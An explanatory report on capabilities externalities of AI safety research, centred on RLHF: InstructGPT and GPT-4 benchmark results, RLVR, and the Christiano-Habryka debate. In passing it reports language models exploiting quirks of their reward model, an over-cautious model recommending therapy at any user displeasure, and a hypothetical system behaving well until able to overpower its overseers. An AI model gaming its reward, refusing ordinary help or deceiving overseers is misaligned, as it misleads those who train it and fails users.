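# Capabilities externalities: how much should AI safety research be discounted for making models more capable?

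## What is a capabilities externality?

A capabilities externality is an increase in the general abilities of AI systems as a side effect of research meant to make them safer. The idea matters mostly to people who fund, count or compare AI safety research. Some critics think research with a large capabilities externality deserves less credit than its safety results suggest, and some would give it no credit or count it as harm.

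An AI company might build a language model, a program that produces text in reply to a request, and find that in its raw state it rambles, misses the point of questions and sometimes produces something offensive. The company pays people to compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one, then trains the model to give the sort of answer they pick. Afterwards the model insults fewer users, but it also follows instructions more closely, writes tighter summaries and produces code that runs more often. The same round of training has made the model both better behaved and a better product.

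The method in this story is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second model to predict which outputs people will judge better, then adjust the first model until the second rates its outputs highly. Many researchers classify RLHF as alignment research, the branch of AI safety concerned with giving AI systems the goals and behaviour that people intend. But the better summaries and code are gains in general capabilities, meaning broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge, planning and following instructions, rather than skill at one narrow application. Researchers track gains in both alignment and capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that give every model a comparable score.

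In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) gave preference training as one example of a capabilities externality. They noted that companies had long used human judgments in search, advertising and translation systems, and that language-model developers were now doing the same for summarization, question-answering and code generation. Because users prefer smarter models, training a model on their preferences may simply make it smarter, even if its developers describe the training as teaching it "human values".

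Some safety researchers have acknowledged that their work may advance capabilities. For *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on RLHF with specialized feedback, the researchers filled in a risk questionnaire about their own work. They hoped that better RLHF would help most on tasks whose goals are hard to specify, including alignment research, and so narrow the gap with easily specified tasks, where raw capability already advances fast, but they called that outcome uncertain. They also wrote that further improvement in reward modelling (training the model that predicts human judgments) might bring further capability gains, hasten the risks from advanced AI, and let people with less expertise train such systems for antisocial ends.

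### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika, machine-learning researchers at UC Berkeley and the University of Illinois, wrote for colleagues who want their work to reduce existential risk, by which they mean risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Their definition starts from a common research practice, in which a researcher picks a safety goal, chooses a metric to represent it, and tries to build a model that scores better on that metric.

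A researcher trying to improve model A on a safety metric could produce model B, which scores higher on the metric but is no more capable in general, or model C, which scores higher and is also more capable in general. C's extra general capability is the capabilities externality. The word "externality" comes from economics, where it means an effect on people who had no part in the decision behind it, like smoke from a factory.

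Models B and C can score the same on the safety metric, so readers cannot tell them apart if a researcher publishes only that metric.

Hendrycks and Mazeika think humanity will eventually need a good deal of capability, but they expect greater intelligence to increase some risks as it reduces others. That is their reason for holding C's extra ability against it, odd as it may seem to penalize a model for being smarter as well as safer. A more intelligent model can more easily avoid mistakes, but it can also act destructively with more skill or serve a malicious user better. An agent with a better picture of the world will cause fewer accidents through ignorance, but it will also be more capable at everything else. If it can plan further ahead, it may avoid irreversible steps, but it can also achieve harder goals. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on an old distinction between intellectual and moral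 virtues, since someone can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind.

The move from A to C combines a measured gain in safety with a rise in raw intelligence that could increase or reduce safety. That is why they call C's effect on overall safety less clear than B's, which is a weaker claim than calling it harmful. Going from an unclear effect to a discount, a cut in the safety value credited to the research, requires the further premise that faster progress in general capabilities makes a catastrophe more likely on balance. The three-model comparison is compatible with that premise but includes no argument for it.

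Research aimed only at making models more capable can also improve their scores on safety measures. Pretraining, the broad first stage of training, makes models more accurate and improves several measures of robustness (how well a model withstands strange or hostile inputs) and monitoring (how well people can spot hazards in it).

Researchers can sometimes split a goal that mixes safety with general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy, or having correct answers, is plainly a general capability. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. An honest model gives the answer it internally represents as true. Someone trying to make models "more truthful" may work only on accuracy, so Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend aiming specifically at calibration and honesty. For preference training, they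 similarly suggest that researchers could model more lasting human values, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, instead of which summary a user likes best.

"General capabilities" is a fairly broad category on this account. The questionnaire they designed for other researchers, which *The Expertise Problem* used, lists general goals that should alert an author to a possible externality. The list includes reasoning, planning and optimization, but also helpfulness, informativeness and executing clear instructions. By that list, much of what RLHF is for counts as capability. A reader who thinks that obeying a clear instruction is itself a safety property will draw the boundary elsewhere and find smaller externalities in the same experiments.

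### Progress beyond the default

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure both how much a method improves its safety metric and how much it raises scores that correlate with general capability. They want to improve what they call the safety-capabilities balance or, more loosely, the ratio of safety to capabilities. They also advise safety researchers to avoid capabilities externalities as far as possible, but other researchers dispute this advice.

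Hendrycks and Mazeika care about the balance between safety and capabilities because they think safety research should improve safety by more than would have happened by default. Models grow more capable each year whether or not anyone works on safety, and some safety scores rise with them, so only improvement beyond that rise counts. They write of improving safety "differentially", citing a 2002 paper on existential risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Safetywashing* (2024), a later benchmark study, similarly defines differential safety progress as the advance of safety properties relative to overall capabilities. Its title refers to the opposite case, in which someone advertises a capability gain as a safety gain.

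A little notation helps here. Let f(c) be the safety score that models of capability c typically get. Suppose a model starts on that line, with capability c₀ and safety score f(c₀), and a new method moves it to capability c₁ and safety score s₁. Then:

capabilities externality = c₁ − c₀

differential safety progress = s₁ − f(c₁)

A method's capabilities externality and its differential safety benefit are separate quantities, and a method can have a lot of both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of capability usually brings half a point of safety. A method that adds four points of capability and two of safety has no differential benefit, because four points of capability would usually bring that much safety anyway. A method that adds four points of capability and five of safety has the same externality, but it adds three more points of safety than usual. Hendrycks and Mazeika's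 Model C is like the first method and leaves the balance between safety and capability unchanged. *The Expertise Problem* expresses hope for a method like the second, which raises capability but helps alignment-relevant tasks more.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with measurements from anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. A model that can do this can flag these inputs for a human or fall back on a cautious default. They hope that future detectors could catch hidden goals or deception in AI systems, but their experiment used ordinary image classifiers.

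The usual score for a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The detector gives every input a number for how anomalous it looks, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher number than a randomly chosen normal one. A detector that guesses at random scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%. An advantage of the AUROC is that it doesn't require choosing in advance how high the number must be to trigger an alarm.

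They plotted this score for a range of models against the models' accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was long the standard test of image recognition. For ordinary models, the points follow a rising trend line, so models that recognise images better are also better at noticing strange ones. A researcher can therefore report progress in anomaly detection just by training a more accurate classifier, even though the resulting model is no safer than expected for its accuracy. Other methods, designed for detection, score above the trend line with little or no gain in accuracy.

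Extended to 100% accuracy, the line reaches an AUROC of only about 88%. An image classifier that made no errors but stayed on this trend would still rank a random anomalous input below a random normal one about 12% of the time. Waiting for capabilities to improve would therefore not be enough to solve anomaly detection, and research would also have to raise AUROC at a given level of accuracy.

Caution about the 88% figure is fair because it comes from extrapolating a trend to a point where the plot has no models, for one safety property and one family of models. The plot does show that, in at least one area, a safety score can rise with general capability and researchers can still improve it separately and demonstrate that they have done so.

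### Three reasons to give research less credit

Nominal safety research is work that its authors, their employers or their funders call safety research, whatever its effect. People who say that a piece of it should count for less may be making quite different complaints.

One complaint is that the research speeds up dangerous AI, which is a capabilities externality in the strict sense. This harm must be subtracted from whatever safety benefit the work has, and if it is large enough, the net effect is negative.

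Another argument is that the work would have happened anyway. If a company's product team would have developed the same training method a few months later because customers wanted it, then the safety researchers who got there first only brought the benefit forward by a few months. But they also did less harm by advancing capabilities, since those capabilities were about to arrive regardless. A critic who says that a method transformed the industry, and also that the industry would have found it right away without the safety researchers, is therefore making two arguments that weaken each other.

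The remaining complaint is that the work does not bear on catastrophic failure. A project to make a customer-service model less rude might add nothing to general capabilities, and might never have happened without the team that did it, but still have no connection to the disasters people fear from advanced AI. Relevance is a separate question from the size of the capabilities externality. Research on detecting deception in AI systems, for example, could be highly relevant and also have a large externality.

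The questionnaire from Hendrycks and Mazeika has items relevant to each complaint. In one item, respondents describe a way the work hastens general capabilities. Another, which Hendrycks and Mazeika describe as a question about counterfactual impact, is meant to identify problems that a future human-level AI would make obsolete. In a further item, respondents describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn against applying the relevance test too narrowly. Accidents in complex systems have many contributing causes, so research that makes a safety feature cheaper or improves an organisation's safety culture may reduce risk without fixing any particular failure.

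This report is about the first complaint and treats the second as a necessary correction to it. Relevance to catastrophe needs a separate assessment.

### What this does to headcounts

Anyone who counts the people working on AI safety has to decide whether to adjust the count for capabilities externalities. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a column that Mint ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reported a count by Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm. Using LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, the firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

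Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety work that included alignment with human values, security, and efforts to keep chatbots from sending users into psychosis. Anthropic still objected that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for Anthropic's staff "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety work runs through all its key teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, and none of the three companies gave its own number.

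The objection has some force, but it also makes the difficulty worse, because the more a company spreads safety across its product teams, the more of its safety staff will be doing work that improves the products. If, for illustration, a third of the 373 work on methods like the preference training described above, people who agree about who is employed where could still reach different totals. Counting that third in full keeps the total at 373, while giving them no credit lowers it to about 250, just over 2% of staff. Someone who thinks their work does net harm would subtract more.

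Counting publications does not solve this problem. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had a language model sort them by title into safety, capabilities or other. By this measure, the safety share of posts fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. Finke called the link between the measure and what he wanted to track dubious, and commenters found specific faults, such as the omission of Anthropic's separate alignment blog. One commenter added that leading AI companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, while many still publish safety work with commercial uses. If that is right, the published record over-represents safety work with commercial uses, which is the work whose credit is in dispute.

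Another commenter dismissed the whole exercise, arguing that none of these companies does safety work that could prevent human extinction. That is the complaint about relevance, and even a perfect measurement of capabilities externalities would not settle it. Readers can't answer either question from a paper's title. To know whether the preference training in a paper moved models along the line or lifted the line, someone has to examine how the training changed the models.

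## What does RLHF do to a model?

RLHF trains a language model that can continue almost any kind of text to respond to requests with the sort of answer people like. In the published experiments, this greatly increased how much people preferred the model's answers but barely changed its average exam score. Whether RLHF has a large capabilities externality therefore depends partly on whether general capability means giving answers people prefer or scoring well on exams.

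Pretraining teaches a model one task, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that comes mostly from the internet. A pretrained model may answer a question, but it may also respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, into a series of models called InstructGPT. When they asked for a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. They picked that prompt to show the contrast, so it isn't a typical case. Still, GPT-3 wrote its assignments in French, so it didn't fail because it was unable to write in the language.

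### Demonstrations, comparisons and rewards

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, and took most of their prompts from customers who were trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website. The labellers wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on these demonstrations. In this step, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns by imitation, much as it did in pretraining.

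Recognising a good answer is usually easier than writing one, so the next step relies on judgments. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the model produced four to nine responses and a labeller ranked them. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse response. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Theirs had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

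Training pushes the reward model to give winners higher numbers than losers. If r(w) is the reward for the winner of a pair and r(l) the reward for the loser, then:

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between two rewards into a probability that a labeller will prefer the first response. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that a labeller will choose A about 69% of the time. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. Training moves the two rewards in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the labeller did not make, so a choice of B moves them more than twice as far as a choice of A.

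The calculation uses only the gap between the two rewards, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction. The reward model learns what makes an answer good only from which answers won. The labellers disagreed with one another on about 27% of comparisons, which limits how well any reward model can predict their choices.

In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The researchers subtract a penalty when the model drifts away from its starting point:

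R = r − β log(π / π₀)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the response, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so the ratio π/π₀ can become enormous. InstructGPT's β was 0.02. If the log ratio for answer A grew to 30, the penalty would be 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, and A's reward would fall from 1.2 to 0.6.

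The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for text like the text it learned from. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained language models against one reward model while checking the results with the other. The two agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training consistently gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the language model was exploiting quirks of the reward model it was trained against.

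### From backflips to ChatGPT

Researchers had experimented with learning from human ratings for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made it work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. For most tasks, 30 minutes to five hours of this work was enough. The team also used about an hour of feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, although it was unclear how to write a reward formula for a backflip by hand.

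Christiano and colleagues gave both a safety reason and a capabilities reason for RLHF from the start. Someone who wants a robot to clean a table has to define "clean" as a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple function will often reward behaviour that doesn't satisfy the person. They connected this problem to the worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from human values, and thought that learning the goal from people would be a significant step towards addressing it. In the paper's introduction, they also wrote that overcoming the difficulty of specifying goals "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

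OpenAI moved the method to language two years later. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues argued that people need natural language to express complex values to AI systems, and that learning rewards for language was a key to making reinforcement learning practical and safe in the real world. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Training used only 5,000 comparisons per style, yet labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

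Training worked less well for summaries. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. They described a mismatch between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what the labellers evaluated. A simple program that copied the first three sentences of every text did slightly better with the same labellers than the model did.

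The same OpenAI team refined the summarization method in 2020, and InstructGPT's developers followed the refined version. Some members of the earlier OpenAI teams then moved to Anthropic. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), written there, compared ways to teach a model human judgments. Learning from ranked preferences worked much better than imitating good examples, and often improved faster as models grew.

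Ouyang and colleagues gave several safety reasons for InstructGPT, including that RLHF was a building block in proposals for aligning AI systems more capable than people, and that work on real products would show researchers which alignment techniques failed. They conceded that this approach does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT models had become the default for the company's paying developers, and described this as the first use of its alignment research in its product. ChatGPT, a conversational model that OpenAI also trained with RLHF, followed in November.

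### What people preferred

InstructGPT's best-known result is that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with RLHF to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without it. On this measure, training on human feedback helped more than making the model a hundred times larger. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model also took little computation, at 60 petaflop/s-days compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining (a petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine performs in a day at a million billion operations per second).

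Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. Some of that advantage has little to do with reinforcement learning, since InstructGPT's share fell to 71% when the researchers put a few examples of good answers in GPT-3's prompt. InstructGPT also beat a model trained only on the demonstrations about 73% of the time, and this result isolates what the labellers' comparisons and PPO contributed. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had learned more than the tastes of the 40 people who produced it.

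The copied summaries are a reason to doubt that a preferred answer shows a more capable model, since labellers may reward something easier to check than quality. But other measurements suggest that InstructGPT was more useful than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also followed explicit constraints more reliably, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs.

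The InstructGPT results also show that a model can follow instructions well without being safe. When told to be respectful, the model produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. When the researchers told the models to be as biased and offensive as possible, the largest InstructGPT model had an average toxicity score of 0.40, while GPT-3 scored 0.29. In another test, GPT-3 responded to a question about shoplifting with a string of unrelated questions, while InstructGPT gave usable advice. Its developers had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training. These results support Hendrycks and Mazeika's decision to list executing clear instructions as a general capability, since the skill is useful to whoever gives the instructions.

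The same algorithm can also train a model to refuse. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The models they trained on both were much harder to provoke into harmful answers than those they trained only on helpfulness, and were still very helpful. In an earlier attempt, they had put too much weight on harmlessness, and the models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The capabilities externality of an RLHF project therefore depends heavily on the criteria its labellers use to compare answers, and a single discount for all RLHF would treat training for safety the same as training for a better product.

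### What the benchmarks recorded

RLHF initially made InstructGPT worse on standard benchmarks. Researchers call this an alignment tax, meaning the performance a developer loses, or the extra cost it takes on, to make a model safer. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the tax by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, so the model kept training on its original task while it learned the new one. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

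| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading and simple reasoning) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the lost performance, but the DROP score without worked examples in the prompt still fell from 27.5 to 15.2. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, strengthening the drift penalty did not recover the lost performance, even when the researchers raised β to 100 times its usual value.

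Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low alignment tax, meaning little loss of performance from alignment, for a safety reason: if aligned models do worse at tasks people care about, developers will be tempted to use unaligned ones. This aim is in tension with the worry about capabilities externalities. A low tax helps a safety method spread, but a tax below zero means the method also makes the model more capable.

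Bai and colleagues found that the effect of RLHF on capabilities depended on model size. They applied RLHF to models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and averaged their accuracy on tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. The small models' scores fell, which the researchers called a severe alignment tax. The two largest models, at 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved when the prompt contained no examples and did about as well as before when it contained some, which the researchers called an alignment bonus. RLHF on ordinary conversation also improved the programming scores of models already trained on code, presumably because it made them better at following instructions in general.

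The training text may account for some of the small models' losses. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the text resembled the largest model's own output more than the smallest's. Even so, anyone who had tested only small models in 2022 would have concluded that RLHF reduces capability, and Bai and colleagues warned against extrapolating from such tests.

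For GPT-4, the gains and losses from RLHF roughly cancelled out. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed more. The score on a chemistry olympiad rose from 51.7% to 63.3% and the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, from 57.5% to 67.5%, while SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. Some of these changes are probably noise. The GRE scores are consistent with a 40-question test, on which ten percentage points is four answers.

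OpenAI concluded that the later training had not substantially changed the base model's capability. But it compared the models only on multiple-choice questions, because its method for sampling free-form answers probably favours a model that can follow instructions. The comparison therefore leaves out free-form questions, where RLHF should help most. In the notation of the previous section, the capabilities externality c₁ − c₀ is 0.3 points if c is the average on these exams. If c is people's preference for a model's answers, InstructGPT's externality was equivalent to a more than hundredfold increase in model size. These figures come from models released by early 2023, and developers have since changed both the models and the training that follows pretraining.

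### New skills or easier access?

Training adds an ability if it enables the model to do something it could not do before with any prompt or any reasonable number of attempts. It elicits an ability if it makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally or with the right prompt.

OpenAI described InstructGPT's training mostly as elicitation. It said that RLHF "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting alone, and that the training could teach little new because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. The share of computation is weak evidence by itself, since a small amount of training can sometimes teach a specific skill. The experiments are better evidence of elicitation. A few examples in the prompt closed some of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and in the Anthropic experiment they removed the advantage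 that RLHF gave the large models. Both results are what one would expect if RLHF had mainly taught the models to recognise what was being asked.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect elicitation. Ziegler and colleagues give the form of the best possible model under the drift penalty:

π(best) ∝ π₀ × e^(r/β)

In the best model, each response's probability is its probability in the starting model multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. This reweights responses the starting model could already produce, so a response that started with zero probability would still have zero probability.

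The reweighting can be extreme, however. With the earlier rewards of 1.2 for answer A and 0.4 for answer B, and a β of 0.1, which Ziegler's team used for news summaries, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000. If the starting model wrote A once for every 3,000 times it wrote B, the optimal model would write them equally often. Real training usually stops short of this optimum. But language models normally give some tiny probability to every possible string of text, so whether an answer is "already in the model" is a matter of degree. A customer has no use for an answer that turns up once in thousands of attempts.

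Bai and colleagues called the question of whether RLHF teaches new skills or concentrates the model on existing behaviour "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". They observed that for much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the drift (the average log ratio from the penalty formula). They showed that small changes to the starting model should produce this pattern, and noted that it resembles drawing many responses from the starting model and keeping the best. They suggested that behaviour learned while this pattern holds might count as existing behaviour.

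Their comparison gives a rough scale for how far a model has moved. Keeping the best of N responses produces a drift of about log N. Ziegler's team set a drift of 6 for the descriptive stories and 10 for the cheerful ones, which would correspond to choosing the best of about 400 drafts and the best of about 22,000. An editor who picked the best of 22,000 drafts would publish much better stories than the author usually writes, but the author would still have written all of them.

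So the evidence favours elicitation, but that doesn't make the externality zero. People use AI systems through the answers they actually give, so making good answers routine is a gain in general capabilities by most definitions, including the one used here. But if RLHF mainly elicits existing abilities, its counterfactual effect is probably smaller, meaning the difference the work makes compared with what others would have done without it. Other developers could also reach an ability already present in a model, by using better prompts or more demonstrations.

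### Rewards from an answer key

Since 2024, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), has become a main way to improve reasoning in language models. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early models trained this way. A developer gives the model a mathematics problem with a known solution or a programming task with tests. The model makes many attempts, usually writing out its reasoning, and a program checks each final answer or runs the tests on the code. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

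In a common version, the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. The successful attempts are 0.75 above average and become more likely, and the failures are 0.25 below and become less likely. If all 16 fail, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

RLVR and RLHF both start from a pretrained model, let it generate responses, score them, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In RLHF, the scores come from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers, and this reward model becomes less reliable the harder a developer optimises against it. RLVR instead uses a program to check responses against an answer key or tests. A correct answer key stays reliable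 under optimisation, although a model can still exploit badly written tests. Developers can therefore optimise harder with RLVR, but only on tasks whose answers a program can check, which rules out writing a condolence letter, for example.

Recent gains in reasoning should be counted as an effect of RLHF only if there is evidence that RLVR was developed from it. The parts the two methods share are poor evidence of this because they are older than RLHF for language models. Christiano and colleagues took their training algorithms from general reinforcement learning research, and Ziegler and colleagues cited researchers who had trained translation and summarization systems with reinforcement learning on automatic scores as early as 2015. RLHF's contribution was a reward learned from human comparisons, which RLVR leaves out. Experience and software from RLHF projects may well have helped the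 teams that built reasoning models, but RLHF research should not be discounted for this until someone documents it.

Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR creates ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models could already produce the reasoning paths found in their RLVR-trained versions. Six popular RLVR algorithms performed similarly, and all were far from making full use of the base model's potential. As training went on, the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could add reasoning patterns that the base model lacked.

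An invented example shows how RLVR can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. With 200 attempts at each, it has a 98% chance of solving each one at least once. After RLVR, it solves one problem in 60% of its attempts and never solves the other. Its average success rate has risen from 2% to 30%, a large gain for anyone who wants an answer on the first try, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

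The 2025 study's conclusion applied to the RLVR methods of its time and left open whether better ones could do more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if training follows a curriculum. There is a plausible mechanism for this. In ordinary RLVR, a model learns nothing from problems so hard that every attempt fails. If it first trains on easier problems that it sometimes solves, it may begin to solve harder ones occasionally, and training can then reward those successes. In that case, whether reinforcement learning adds ability would depend less on the algorithm than on which problems a developer sets and in what order.

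## Did research on RLHF bring powerful AI closer?

RLHF could have sped up AI even if it gave language models no new abilities. Models that answer properly attract customers, and this draws investors, who pay for bigger models and more researchers. RLHF's effect on the pace of AI therefore depends mostly on how ChatGPT changed the industry, how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, and how soon someone else would have built the same thing.

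Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka publicly debated whether RLHF research had brought powerful AI closer in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI until the start of 2021, was the lead author of the 2017 work on backflips and Atari games, and TIME calls him one of RLHF's principal architects. Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports the AI safety community. Their guesses ranged from a few days to 16 weeks, but were not all about the same thing.

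### ChatGPT and the commercial bottleneck

The argument began when Christiano posted a defence of his RLHF work. He believed the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected this to have problems eventually, because people may be unable to judge what a very capable system is doing, and such a system could behave well until it was strong enough to overpower its overseers. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in how it might fail later. Christiano worked on RLHF to show that it was practical and to get people working on its deeper problems.

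He did not think this had sped up AI much. He wrote that imitation learning works nearly as well as RLHF, and that cruder techniques can fix many of the obvious problems. More generally, he argued that safety researchers' accidental contribution to AI progress should usually be a small part of the total, because they are a small fraction of the people working on AI and aren't trying to speed it up.

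Habryka replied that he was "very confused" to read this so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He argued that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been that their makers couldn't stop them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF removed this commercial bottleneck. He guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

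Christiano instead attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk with ordinary users and releasing it in a way that let far more people try it. Earlier models were mainly tools for developers. Another commenter stressed that ChatGPT was free. Most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or how good GPT-3 already was, so ChatGPT came as a shock. Christiano thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He expected that without ChatGPT the public would have noticed this progress a little later, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

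GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano was right, ChatGPT brought the public's discovery of language models forward by roughly 15 weeks. It brought the technology forward by less, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when ChatGPT appeared.

### From dollars to weeks

Christiano at first thought the $10 billion figure was unreasonable, because AI investment had also been affected by the success of the transformer (the neural-network design behind modern language models), the existence of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to invest in it and the release of GPT-3. Giving each of these a similarly large share of the credit would add up to many times the total. He later pointed out a flaw in this objection. The variances of independent causes add up, not their sizes. If the standard deviation of AI investment is $100 billion, a hundred independent causes worth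 $10 billion each could account for all of it, because √(100 × 10²) = 100.

The two men also had different totals in mind. Habryka put AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what companies such as Google spent internally. Ten billion dollars would be 2–5% of that total, an increase Christiano said he could probably accept. Habryka also guessed that AI investment varies by about 50% from year to year and that half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depends on how well products do. To have raised investment by $10 billion, ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of that amount, which he found believable for the most successful AI product up to then.

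Nobody in the discussion had measured total spending. One commenter calculated that $50 billion a year would pay for about 55,000 staff and their equipment at a single company, a large part of the workforce at any big technology firm. The commenter guessed that the major companies together were spending about $50 billion. Ten billion dollars would be 20% of that, but a smaller total makes it harder to believe that one chatbot moved $10 billion.

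Christiano then guessed that raising total investment by 2–5% would bring AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people) 1–2 weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he thought OpenAI could have delayed AGI by 1–4 weeks by not releasing ChatGPT.

Habryka expected the extra money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. That turns Christiano's 1–2 weeks into 3–10 weeks. Habryka then raised the figure to 8–16 weeks to account for the chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified competition and for the tendency of investment to attract more investment.

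| Whose estimate | What it covers | How much closer it brought powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Implied by Habryka's half share | RLHF's part in ChatGPT's effect | At least 4–8 weeks |

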